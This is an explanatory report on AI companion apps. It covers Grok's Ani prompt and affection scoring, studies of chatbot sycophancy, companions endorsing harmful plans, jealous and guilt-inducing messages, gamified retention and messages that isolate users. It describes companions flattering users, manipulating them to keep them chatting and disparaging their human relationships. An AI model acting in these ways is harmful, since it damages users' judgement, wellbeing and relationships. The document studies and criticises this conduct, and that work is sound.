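Outsiders can usually only guess whether a company told its companion to escalate intimacy, but the instructions for Ani, one of Grok's companions, became public. Ani is an animated 22-year-old in a short black dress who talks to users aloud. According to Gizmodo, Elon Musk announced the companions on 14 July 2025 for subscribers to SuperGrok, the paid version, but a reviewer in Tom's Guide's *I tried Grok’s new companion feature* found them free in the iPhone app. Know Your Meme's *Grok Ani AI Companion* records that users on X were sharing what they said were Ani's instructions on the day of the announcement.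 404 Media later found that Grok's own website was exposing the prompts for Ani and other characters.

The copy posted as *xAI Ani System Prompt* casts Ani as the user's "CRAZY IN LOVE girlfriend" in a committed, codependent relationship. Ani expects "UNDIVIDED ADORATION", is extremely jealous, and shouts expletives when jealous. On sex, xAI told Ani to "be explicit and initiate most of the time". It also told Ani to avoid asking whether users were comfortable with a topic, on the grounds that such questions feel unnatural, although asking is the simplest way for a companion to find out that it has gone too far.

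The same instructions also required Ani to talk as if she and the user had just met and to be "slightly flirty", so she had to be both a new acquaintance and a devoted girlfriend. However a model resolved this contradiction, Ani would be attracted to the user from the first conversation, regardless of what the user had said.

### How the affection score works

Ani also had a "romance meter", a score from 0 to 100. The scoring rules come from a file of Grok's settings, which cyoungberg posted on the code-sharing site GitHub as *Grok Companion Extracted Params*. An anonymous post is not ideal evidence, but part of it has independent support. The file assigns Ani a tone of voice for each range of scores. The copy of Ani's prompt in *xAI Ani System Prompt* contains the line for the second-lowest range, word for word, and a Chinese version on the same page contains a translation of the line for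 the next range up. This strongly suggests that the score changed Ani's live instructions.

The system uses a language model to judge each exchange and add or subtract points. It has a separate set of rules for each of three stages, called neutral, interested and intimate.

| What the user does | Neutral | Interested | Intimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greets Ani | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes ordinary conversation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
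| Shows interest in Ani's life and personality | +1 to +3 | +2 to +4 | +2 to +4 |
| Is creative, kind and curious about Ani | +3 to +6 | +4 to +7 | +3 to +4 |
| Shares something personal | +1 to +3 | +2 to +4 | +1 to +2 |
| Makes a light romantic comment | +5 to +10 | +6 to +12 | +2 to +4 |
| Makes a sexual compliment or raises a sexual topic | no rule | no rule | +5 to +10 |
| Is inappropriate for the stage | −5 to −10 | −8 to −14 | no rule |
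| Is rude or obnoxious | −3 to −8 | −4 to −10 | −5 to −10 |

Suppose a user opens a chat with a score of 28, in the neutral range. Saying hello raises it to 29. A question about Ani's home town adds 1 to 3 points, and a story about a bad week at work adds another 1 to 3, bringing the score to between 31 and 35. The user then says he wishes they could watch the stars together. That light romantic comment adds 5 to 10 points, for a total between 36 and 45. Ani is now in the interested range, with instructions to speak in a soft, light-hearted voice. If the user had instead made a sexual remark that the model classified as inappropriate for the stage, the score would have fallen to between 21 and 30.

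If the model gave the flirtatious comment a middling score, it earned at least 7 points, the most that the greeting, the question and the shared confidence could have earned. Romance earns the most in the first two stages of the relationship, but in the intimate stage a sexual compliment earns 5 to 10 points, while an account of the user's hardships earns 1 or 2.

On these settings, kindness and curiosity raise the same score as flirting, so a user who treats Ani as a friend will still eventually move the relationship towards sex. At 76 points, Ani switches to a "sexy velvety voice" and becomes open to sexual topics. A user who began at 6 and sent only kind, curious messages would get there in 11 to 20 messages. This assumes that the interested rules apply all the way up to 75, which is uncertain because the file divides the scores into five ranges but has only three sets of rules, and does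 not match them up exactly.

Ani's affection score can fall, which slows the relationship down. Users lose points for rudeness, repetition and bad timing, but not for seeming uninterested in romance.

### What the levels unlock

Relationship levels give the user a visible reason to continue, and many apps besides Grok use them. In cyoungberg's file, an outfit change labelled "Hot" requires 200 experience points, which the app displays as level 3. A user who asks too early gets the reply "We need to reach level 3." The file does not show how the affection score converts into experience points.

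It is less clear whether levels also controlled sexual conversation. Social Media Today reported at launch that users had to reach a certain relationship level before Ani would enter its sexual mode, and MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* gave a similar account. But in the leaked instructions, the direction to be explicit did not mention any level. Higher scores may have made sexual talk more likely without being required for it.

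Relationship levels still worked in broadly this way at the start of 2026. Testers for Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) used Grok between November 2025 and 22 January 2026. They found that talking to a companion and doing things it "likes" raised the level, and that streaks of use unlocked clothing. Ani steered conversations towards sex, and the app sent notifications inviting users to continue sexual scenarios. By then, users had to pay for full access to the companions.

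Common Sense Media did not publish point values, so its tests support the general mechanism but not the numbers in the table. Those numbers probably date from soon after launch, since the file lists only Ani and two versions of a red panda called Rudy. xAI can change these settings at any time, and neither source shows how the score works in December 2026.

### Romance in long conversations

If romance keeps people talking, a company that wants longer conversations has a reason to encourage it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation between romance and longer conversations. The researchers studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots and whose logs showed signs of delusion, such as believing they had invented faster-than-light travel. Most of the conversations were with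 GPT-4o, not companion apps. A language model labelled the messages for features such as romantic interest, and its labels agreed moderately well with the researchers' own on a sample of 560.

After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. The researchers estimated this with a regression of roughly this form:

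log(messages remaining) = a + b × romance + c × position

Here romance is 1 if the message expresses romantic interest and 0 otherwise, and position is how far through the conversation the message comes. With natural logarithms, the remaining conversation is eᵇ times as long after a romantic message as after a non-romantic one, so a doubling means b is about 0.69.

The regression result largely reflects that romantic messages appear in long conversations. It does not show that mentioning love makes a conversation longer. Position is measured relative to the length of the conversation, so a message halfway through a 40-message conversation is treated the same as one halfway through a 400-message conversation, though the first has 20 messages left and the second has 200.

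Long conversations may simply give romance more time to develop. Loneliness or an absorbing piece of role-play could also cause both long conversations and romance. Differences between people are a particular problem in this sample because one participant sent 31% of all the messages. If that person had unusually long and romantic conversations, they could account for much of the correlation. Moore and colleagues allowed for such clustering in their margins of error, but that does not remove its effect on the estimate itself.

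It is also unclear from the logs who started the romance. Once a user had expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. This suggests that chatbots readily return affection, but it doesn't show that they introduce it. Moore and colleagues acknowledge in their abstract that romance could "promote or result from" excessive use, but their conclusion says that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations". The evidence supports only the abstract's more cautious wording. To test the stronger claim, researchers could randomly assign consenting users to chatbots that either return affection or politely decline it, and compare how long the users talk.

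A correlation alone may still influence training. A reward model such as Chai's could score romantic replies higher because they occur in long conversations, even if those replies don't make the conversations longer.

### Users who want the companion to lead

Many people choose a romantic companion because they want romance, and they may not enjoy one that waits for permission before every compliment. The woman whose AI partner asked whether she would be willing said yes immediately, and the relationship was still going after more than a year. Ten of the 16 relationships in Chen and Hiniker's study were ongoing when the researchers spoke to the participants. A reviewer on Apple's App Store praised Ani's memory and role-playing, and warned that the character was "super spicy" and meant for adults.

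Other evidence suggests wider demand for sexual content. Bell (2026), in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*, reported that sexual and other "not safe for work" uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. The figure covers all of Grok, so it does not show how many people want a companion that initiates sex.

This is a good argument against a general ban on companions that make the first move, but it does not justify ignoring a refusal. Both women who complained about sexual content were already in romantic relationships with their companions, and one of them remained in hers. They had accepted romance, but not sex in the middle of a lesson or a dinner. MiniMax found that users often regenerate a confession of love, which may also mean that people want the companion to take the initiative but still want control over what happens.

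Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions match the user's own level of intimacy instead of always trying to raise it. A companion could still flirt first under this advice, if it backed off when the user changed the subject and did not try again a few messages later. Developers could test this with scripted users who welcome romance, want only friendship, or accept romance but refuse sex. Given its leaked settings, Ani would probably suit only the users who welcome romance.

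## Agreement without resistance

Close relationships involve a good deal of friction. A friend may disagree, refuse a favour or be too tired to talk. People learn from disagreement how their behaviour looks to others, and from refusals what another person's limits are. A couple has to compromise when one wants to go out and the other wants to sleep. Making up after a quarrel takes an apology and usually an admission of fault, and it shows both people that the relationship can survive a quarrel. "It doesn't make us feel good, this friction, but we learn from it," said Anat Perry, a social psychologist who wrote *In defense of social friction* (2026), in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

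Disagreements between partners can be constructive, depending on how the couple resolve them, according to *Breaking the cycle of emotional flooding*. *A Relational Turbulence Theory Perspective on Interpersonal Conflict*, which concerns couples who have just become parents, links open discussion to reaching a resolution, and attempts to dominate the conversation to lower satisfaction. A companion that never shouted or sulked would spare its user something harmful, but it might also remove useful kinds of disagreement.

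Companions have almost no needs that compete with the user's, because software doesn't get tired or have a bad day at work. When a companion seems hurt, users can replace its reply instead of repairing the relationship, which they couldn't do with a friend. One user told Hiniker and colleagues that when her companion begged her not to abandon it, she sometimes comforted it and sometimes pressed "regenerate" to get a different reply, although erasing the plea made her feel bad. Disagreement and refusal are harder to remove, since developers train many models to refuse some requests.

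### Claims, feelings and requests

Critics use "sycophancy" for several behaviours that can occur separately. Suppose a user says her sister has never cared about her, describes how furious she is, and asks for help writing a message to end the relationship. A companion can agree with the claim, validate the anger or comply with the request. It can say the situation sounds painful without agreeing that the sister never cared, or help write the message but advise the user not to send it that night.

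*Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) similarly distinguishes between agreeing with false claims, uncritically accepting someone's interpretation of events, and reinforcing an emotion. In its example of the third, a chatbot tells a person furious with a colleague that anyone would feel the same. The reply contains no false claims about the colleague, but it may make the person angrier. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) treats validation as a problem only when it becomes excessive.

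A chatbot can flatter people by contradicting them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" and is told "You did what's right for you." Hiniker and her co-authors noticed that when chatbots disagreed with users, it was often because the users had put themselves down. Counting disagreements would therefore overstate how much a companion resists its users.

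One of Chen and Hiniker's participants told her companion on the app BIMOBIMO that she gave up easily when things got hard. It replied that retreating protected her from getting hurt and was "actually a very smart thing to do". She came to trust it more and ask for its judgement more often. Giving up can be sensible, but the companion praised the habit without asking what she had given up or why.

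The Maoxiang user whose companion turned every topic to sex also said that when she described a problem with her boyfriend, it would tell her that she was right and he was wrong. She enjoyed having someone on her side. A friend might offer the same comfort, but may also have met the boyfriend and might eventually say that he has a point.

### Sycophancy in personal advice

The best figures on how often a chatbot agrees without resistance come from Claude, Anthropic's general assistant. The company's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader, itself a Claude model, assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged and gave praise only in proportion to merit.

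Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships accounted for 12% of the guidance conversations and about a third of the sycophantic ones. Claude typically agreed that the other person was at fault after hearing only the user's account, or helped a user read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

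Anthropic attributes part of the problem to pressure from users. People pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% elsewhere. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But unless pushback has a far stronger effect when the subject is a partner, it explains little of the difference between subjects. If six more conversations in every 100 involve pushback, and pushback adds nine percentage points to the risk, the overall rate of sycophancy rises by only about half a percentage point. A plausible cause of the remaining gap is that Claude hears only one side of the story.

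The company then trained newer models on invented relationship conversations that included this kind of pressure. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance, although other differences between the models may have contributed. The company used its own model to grade its own product, and staff checked only a small subset of the grades by hand.

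These figures do not measure how often companions are sycophantic. Training for longer conversations could make a companion more agreeable than Claude, while a bad-tempered character created by a user could be much less agreeable. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tested four general models with 368 prompts based on how people talk to companions. The models reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries. A developer who builds a companion on a general model may therefore start with one that already tends to encourage closeness.

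### Effects on willingness to repair a conflict

Cheng and her colleagues tested whether agreement makes people less willing to make up after a quarrel. They first gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided that the poster was at fault, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time on average, often in neutral-sounding language. In an example published by Stanford (2026), a user had pretended to their girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" but credited the user with "a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

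The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being someone the forum had judged at fault, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour. Those who read the endorsement were 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship in one experiment, and 21% less willing in the other. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Those who used the sycophantic version were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, a difference of about half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Of those whose chatbot had agreed with them, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

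Because the comparison chatbot disapproved of the user, the experiments show that agreement and criticism have different effects, but not how much of the difference comes from agreement making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking a side. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that criticism may have produced part of Cheng's result, although blame is a different measure from willingness to apologise. Cheng and her co-authors also found that people often took neutral replies as approval. If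 participants did so here, the comparison would understate the effect of agreement.

Ibrahim's team also found that, after one conversation about a personal problem, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them. The difference was small, at 0.18 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic chatbot would expect to need more effort than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 55% of the time. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough, which could lead them to skip talking to a friend about it.

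In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, those assigned to the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The sycophantic group did not spend less time with other people. The researchers had registered satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure rather than a main one, so the result needs repeating. Both teams used general chatbots with no persona or shared history. A companion that users love might influence them more, or they might discount its support because they expect it to take their side.

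### What companions refuse

Several tests have examined whether companions will oppose a harmful plan. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) posed as three troubled teenagers and asked ten chatbots to support six bad ideas, such as dropping out of school or dating a teacher. Two of the chatbots, Nomi and Replika, were companions that Clark asked to act as therapists. A table in the article shows five endorsements for Nomi and three for Replika, or eight out of a possible 12. The article's text gives seven, but eight is probably right, because both of the article's tables add up to 20 endorsements across all ten chatbots, while the text gives 19. The other eight chatbots endorsed 12 of 48 ideas, or 25%.

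All ten chatbots opposed trying cocaine, and nine opposed taking a knife to school. But nine supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month without speaking to another human. The chatbots consistently opposed familiar dangers such as drugs and weapons, but rarely objected to withdrawal from other people. Some raised concerns at first but gave way when Clark pressed them. This was a small pilot by one researcher, and two companions are too few to represent the whole market.

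*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 companion platforms and 10 general assistants with simulated teenage crises involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and drug use. Two paediatricians, who did not know which chatbot had written each reply, judged 22% of the companions' replies appropriate, compared with 83% of the assistants'. This is stronger evidence of poor safeguards than of compliance, because a reply can be inappropriate without being agreeable. Both studies date from 2025, and a later review, *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, notes that chatbots have become much better at answering explicit statements about suicide.

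Diverting Hate, a nonprofit that works against online radicalisation, tried a different kind of pressure. Its article *The Partner Who Cannot Refuse* describes sending 102 scripted prompts to Character.AI, Kindroid and CrushOn.AI. When the testers ordered each companion to have no opinions or limits of its own, Character.AI and CrushOn.AI accepted every command, while Kindroid answered, "I'm not yours to own." The article quotes striking replies but describes no repeat runs, scoring rules or second rater, so its examples show what these apps can produce rather than what they usually do.

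The testers also told the companions that women treat dating as a marketplace and are incapable of loyalty. Character.AI and Kindroid disputed this, but both became gentler when the user said this was the only place where nobody would call him a misogynist for his feelings. Diverting Hate concluded that their resistance had collapsed. However, Character.AI replied, "You are not a misogynist for feeling hurt", which comforts the user without accepting his claim about women. Kindroid gave way more clearly in another scenario. When asked whether a real woman had been wrong to reject the user, it eventually said she had made "a stupid, blind mistake".

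### Jealousy and manufactured arguments

Ani's jealousy contradicts the idea that companions never resist, and Chen and Hiniker's participants encountered similar behaviour on other platforms. The Maoxiang user was acting out a lecture with her companion as the professor when it became fixated on a male student sitting beside her. It also repeatedly asked whether she loved it and expressed doubt when she said yes. The BIMOBIMO user's companion angrily blocked her during arguments, and she had to win it back.

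A Character.AI user told her companion about her real boyfriend, and it asked why she had another man. She started calling him her "boy best friend", and the companion responded slightly better. When she visited her boyfriend's city, the companion sent her phone notifications asking why she wasn't with it and saying "I could be better."

The Maoxiang and BIMOBIMO users are the same two women whose companions praised giving up and always took their side. Each companion agreed with its user about her own life but still quarrelled with her, and the Maoxiang companion's accusations were about her devotion to it. Two people are too few to establish a pattern, but their accounts suggest a more precise claim, that companions seldom resist continued use.

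On this version, what matters is how the user can bring the friction to an end.

| Friction | How the user can end it | Likely effect on use |
|---|---|---|
| The companion says the boyfriend may have a point | Think about it, or disagree and move on | Uncertain, as the user may leave annoyed |
| The companion refuses to support a dangerous plan | Drop the plan or the subject | Uncertain, as the user may try another app |
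| The companion keeps asking whether the user loves it | Keep reassuring it | More messages |
| The companion blocks the user after a quarrel | Win it back | More messages, and perhaps a payment |

A companion that disagrees about the boyfriend or refuses to go along with a dangerous plan can help the user, even if the session ends sooner. Demands for reassurance and manufactured quarrels give the user only relief from a problem the companion created. Hiniker and colleagues argue that these tactics work because people feel driven to restore peace in a relationship and to defend themselves against false accusations. That drive helps people stay together in human relationships, but in a companion app it leads users to use up their daily allowance of free messages.

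At least one companion, XiaoIce, could suggest that its user go to bed. Not every companion in Chen and Hiniker's study resisted when a user wanted to leave. When a Replika user said she wanted to go out and talk to people instead, her companion agreed that this might be good for her, then reminded her that "until then, you always have me". But Chen and Hiniker describe no companion that suggested stopping before the user did.

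Some hostility may also reduce use. One Character.AI companion told its user that she looked like an idiot and ordered her to change her dress before a party, and she eventually wanted to end the relationship. Another user had created this character, basing it on a figure from a book who had a mental illness, so its aggression may have come from the story rather than from training for engagement. Other users presumably enjoy a jealous character, as some readers of novels do.

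Treating every quarrel as a trick to prolong the session could make the narrower claim impossible to disprove. A company could test the claim by randomly assigning some users to a version that filters out unprompted accusations, then comparing how much each group writes and whether they come back. Outsiders could test it with scripted users who respond to a jealous remark by apologising, changing the subject or saying goodnight. If changing the subject ends the quarrel as quickly as apologising does, the quarrel does little to keep the user talking.

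### The case for a companion that doesn't judge

The best defence of agreeable companions is that many people have no kind and honest friend to turn to. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots for advice, found that those who valued a chatbot's affirmation often lacked comparable support from other people. One transgender participant said that looking for affirmation elsewhere could be "disheartening, and even transphobic within the LGBTQ community". For such users, the alternative to an agreeable chatbot may be hostility or no support at all. Other participants disliked chatbots that acted like a "yes man", and one feared that chatbots would never question a user's harmful habits.

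Freedom from judgement can also help an anxious person start talking. Someone who dreads telling her flatmate that she is moving out can try several clumsy versions on a companion without anyone she knows hearing them. But the flatmate may get upset or ask her to stay until summer, and a companion that accepts her first attempt gives her no practice at responding. She needs one that can play a difficult flatmate without judging her. This defence therefore supports patience and privacy more strongly than it supports agreement.

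Ibrahim and colleagues' trial provides some evidence that the benefits of agreement are brief. Participants felt better after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than after talking to the other versions, but their emotional well-being was no better over three weeks. The effects on the main outcomes did not depend on the strength of participants' social networks. However, the researchers chose topics on which the user might be acting unwisely, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. The results therefore provide little evidence about cases where agreement is also good advice, such as when someone needs to hear that being transgender is nothing to be ashamed of.

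Removing sycophancy might also make a companion seem colder. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that people who perceive a chatbot as sycophantic also tend to perceive it as empathetic, and warns that the warmth people want may be what makes a chatbot sycophantic. Two other results suggest that developers can separate warmth from sycophancy. In Brewster and colleagues' test, the general assistants were rated empathetic in 93% of conversations and the companions in only 42%, and the assistants' replies were also far more appropriate. Cheng and colleagues found that a warm, human-like tone did not change how much a sycophantic reply affected people's willingness to apologise. The harm came from what the reply endorsed, so a developer could keep the warm tone and change the advice.

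Anthropic describes a conversation in which a user asked whether their texts to someone were anxious and clingy. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the texts themselves were not clingy, but pointed out that the user had been describing anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

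## How apps reward time spent alone with a companion

Companion apps reward use with coins, gifts and higher levels. Some companions also discourage users from seeing other people, for instance by complaining about a boyfriend. Only the second practice encourages isolation directly, though critics tend to describe both as isolating. A daily coin goes to anyone who opens the app, whether for a minute on the way to a party or for a whole evening at home, so it reduces time with friends only if the extra use comes out of that time. A message that belittles the user's friends can do harm even if it takes only seconds to read.

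In their INTIMA test, Kaffee and colleagues score a reply as "isolation" if it presents the chatbot as better than human company, and separately as "retention engagement" if it tries to keep the user talking after answering the question. A model can do either without the other. "Tell me more about your sister" prolongs the chat without criticising her, while "your sister will never understand you" criticises her but might end the chat.

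### Coins, levels and streaks

Replika users earn experience points by chatting, with no daily limit, according to Replika's *What is XP and how does it work?* Users who earn enough points move up a level and receive coins. At level 3, for example, Replika gives 20 coins, plus gems for subscribers. Users can spend these on clothes and furniture, or on changing the companion's looks and personality. Replika also rewards users for opening the app each day and gives them a surprise gift on the seventh consecutive day, after which the count starts again.

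The daily reward mainly supports retention, while the points mainly support longer conversations. Someone who opens the app for a minute on seven consecutive days gets the gift but few points, while someone who talks for seven hours one Sunday gets plenty of points but no gift.

A third set of rewards encourages users to explore the app. When Replika introduced "Quests", it offered coins, gems and gifts for tasks such as exchanging photos, dressing up and looking at the companion's diary. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, describes these missions as a way to "gamify" chats.

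Replika's levels are based on points that record how much people chat, regardless of what the companion has learned about them. Even Ani's affection score, despite its faults, depended on what the user said. Replika's reasonable explanation for the levels is that a companion needs time and feedback to learn about its user, and the company says that a Replika knows its user noticeably better by level 30.

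In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) list Replika's streaks as an example of gamification, the use of game-like rewards to increase participation. They do not consider such features always harmful. They ask that the features mainly serve users, and that users know what the features are for and can turn them off.

Joshi and her co-authors also warn about variable rewards, which keep people on a platform because they are unpredictable. Chatbots are already somewhat unpredictable. A developer could make their replies more random, but the authors give no example of a companion company doing so.

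### An audit of five apps

Rauh and colleagues looked for such features in Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. They started with a list of more than 130 apps, kept those that focused on simulated relationships and allowed plenty of customisation, and chose the five with the most users.

In November 2025, one researcher followed a script in each app and recorded the screen. The first round covered signing up and creating a character, and the second covered all the free features. In the third, the researcher bought in-app currency and a subscription, tried the paid features and then cancelled. The script also included breaks of 4 and 25 hours, to see what notifications arrived and how the character behaved afterwards. The whole team annotated the first round. For the later rounds, two people annotated each app independently and compared their notes.

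The team sorted the dark patterns they found into three groups. Information-flow patterns hide, delay or distort something the user needs to know. Paradot announced that it was creating memories, but showed a sales pitch to anyone who clicked to see them. Choice-architecture patterns restrict or skew the user's options. Linky put its daily reward on the subscription screen, so users were likely to see subscription offers every day. The third group covers patterns that did not fit the first two.

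| App | Information flow | Choice architecture | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | 63 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | 53 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | 51 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | 50 |
| All five | 87 | 100 | 89 | 276 |

These totals are a weak measure of how strongly each app rewards time. Many of the patterns concern money, and more than half of the choice-architecture patterns just presented options unequally, such as by giving the company's preferred option a large button. Nomi has no games, levels or shop, yet its total is only one lower than Paradot's, which awards "relationship points". An app with more screens also has more places to find a dark pattern, and the count gives a small "decline" button the same weight as a large number of notifications.

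The engagement features are a better guide. In the table below, a dash means that Rauh and her co-authors do not report the feature for that app.

| Feature | Replika | Linky | Paradot | HiWaifu | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency for the first use each day | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Relationship levels | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Currency for turning on notifications | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
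| Currency for trying particular features | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Some form of "playing by appointment" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Playing by appointment" is a term from research on games for designs that make people play at times set by the game. In a farming game, for example, crops may wither if the player doesn't harvest them in time. Rauh and her colleagues use the term more broadly, to include characters that express worry when the user has been away and apps that send unprompted notifications. A user may lose nothing by ignoring a notification, so the finding that all five apps use the pattern is weaker than it sounds.

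Linky was the most like a game, with daily tasks, slot-machine games and leaderboards that ranked users by activity. It also sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive, and users had to change at least four settings on two screens to turn them off. Some notifications seemed to come from other people and some from AI characters, and the researchers could not always tell which.

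HiWaifu had no daily reward, but it suggested similar characters whenever the user closed a chat. An app with a large catalogue can keep a user who has tired of one character by offering another. Nomi depends much more on the user's bond with a single companion, although subscribers can create others.

### What the audit could not see

The audit describes a new user's experience. The researchers could not explore features that unlock at higher levels, and a 25-hour break is too short to trigger messages like Seewa AI's emails, which go out after several days of silence. They registered their account as male and asked for female characters, so other users may see different content.

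The apps have also changed since November 2025. Replika released version 2.0 in 2026 and calls it the platform's first full rebuild.

Annotators disagreed about 23 of the 276 dark patterns, or about 8%. They had already discussed their notes, so this figure doesn't measure how often two people would independently flag the same feature. Disagreement was highest in the "other" group, at 11 of 89. Several of those disputes were about rewards, such as currency for inviting friends and features locked behind a level. The annotators agreed that these features existed but disagreed about when an ordinary way of engaging users becomes manipulative. The audit is therefore good evidence that the rewards are common in popular apps, but weaker evidence that any particular reward harms users.

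### Diaries, worry and unprompted messages

Coins give users the same reason to return that any game might. A companion can give them another by seeming to have a life of its own while they are away. Replika's diary lists what the character "did" and "thought" in the user's absence. New entries appear without any effort from users, but those who are curious have to open the app to read them, and a Quest rewards them for looking at the diary. Rauh and her co-authors found that some entries also seemed to steer users towards certain topics and encourage personal disclosure.

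Nika AI also rewards long conversations. Chen and Hiniker note that its companion writes a journal entry about what happened and how it felt, but only once a conversation passes fifty exchanges.

A companion's expressions of worry make it seem unkind to stay away. Replika's help page tells users that "More interaction means a happier Replika with a better mood!", which implies that a user's absence leaves the companion less happy. One reviewer on Apple's App Store was sometimes too busy to say hello, and their Replika had said it was bored and lonely. The reviewer asked the company to let companions have company of their own. The reviewer loved the app and was not complaining about manipulation, but had started to feel responsible for the companion's time alone.

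Users may have this feeling even when they know that a message serves the company. The Maoxiang user in Chen and Hiniker's study said her companion's unprompted messages might partly be the platform's way of getting her to chat. She still came to believe that the companion might fear being ignored, because it could feel "alive" only by talking to her.

A ChatGPT user in the same study told his companion that he was tired of studying and asked how it was. It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it "when you're busy or life starts getting better", which presented an improvement in his life as a loss for the companion. He asked what had made it concerned, and the conversation turned from his tiredness to its supposed fears. ChatGPT is a general assistant, so a model can produce such messages without a companion app's coins and levels.

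Some people enjoy companions that seem alive. Rauh and her team searched Google Play reviews for comments on human-like features and found 22 relevant reviews that praised them and 16 that criticised them. They examined only the 20 closest matches for each app, so these numbers do not measure opinion among users generally. Still, removing every diary and unprompted message would probably take away something that some users value.

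### Messages that compete with other people

Hiniker and colleagues treat isolating users as a dark pattern in its own right. They define it as suggesting that the user build a relationship with the chatbot to the exclusion of relationships with other people. They argue that companies can make money this way by convincing users that the chatbot is their best or only source of support, so that they spend more time with it and pay for access.

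The examples vary widely in seriousness. In the mildest, chatbots told users "I'm here" and offered to listen, as any friend might, without excluding anyone else. In the most serious, one companion offered to help the user persuade their parents to leave town for a while, and another complained that parents "always get in the way" and suggested running away.

A chatbot said that ghosting, or cutting off contact without explanation, is sometimes "a necessary boundary" and drafted a message ending contact with someone. That might be good advice if the person was an abusive friend rather than an annoying one, but Hiniker and her co-authors do not give enough of the conversation to tell. They drew on interviews, the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and a researcher's exploratory chats with Character.AI, but they do not say how often any of the messages appeared.

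In Chen and Hiniker's interviews, a Replika user who feared dying alone was reassured by the chatbot's reply, "you have me." The reply did not belittle anyone, and it came with a prediction that she would make friends.

The companion on BIMOBIMO went further. When the user's parents did not support her plan to go to a concert, it told her they might not understand how precious the experience was to her. It promised to stand by her if others did not understand, and to create memories with her that belonged "only to us". This presented the companion as understanding her when her parents did not. However, it was also encouraging her to go to a concert, which would not keep her at home alone with the app.

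The clearest case of competition is the Character.AI companion that sent its user jealous notifications while she was visiting her boyfriend's city. Like any notification, these prompted her to open the app. The companion also used them to ask what her boyfriend did for her, which invited her to compare him unfavourably with it. She disliked this possessiveness but was still in a relationship with the companion when the researchers interviewed her.

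The Replika user's companion, by contrast, agreed that she should go out and talk to people. It reminded her that she could always come back but did not discourage her from going, and she eventually decided that she no longer needed its support. The companion's reply and the notifications about the boyfriend show that companions are neither always hostile to human relationships nor always good for users' social lives. The study is too small to show which kind of message is more typical.

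It is also unclear why a companion becomes possessive. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) compares the behaviour to attachment anxiety in people, and warns that a companion could send frequent anxious messages or react badly when the user mentions someone else. It cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told a user, "Actually, you're not happily married." That chatbot was part of a search engine and had no relationship levels, so a model can evidently pick up jealous behaviour, perhaps from fiction, without a company designing a product around it.

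Some users choose jealous companions. Linky has a category for "yandere" characters, a Japanese term for lovers whose devotion becomes obsessive or violent. Someone who picks such a character has asked for jealousy within a story, not for jealous messages about a real boyfriend. A model that cannot distinguish the story from the user's life may produce such messages anyway.

Unprompted messages can also encourage users to contact other people. Replika's current App Store description advertises "proactive check-ins" and nudges to reconnect with a friend or start a hobby. Klochko, the company's chief executive, says the rebuilt app will know about the people in a user's life and suggest contacting them. These are marketing claims, and the company does not say how often the app will make such suggestions. But apps that send notifications asking why a user is with someone else could just as easily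 use the same system to suggest ringing that person.

### Loneliness as a source of revenue

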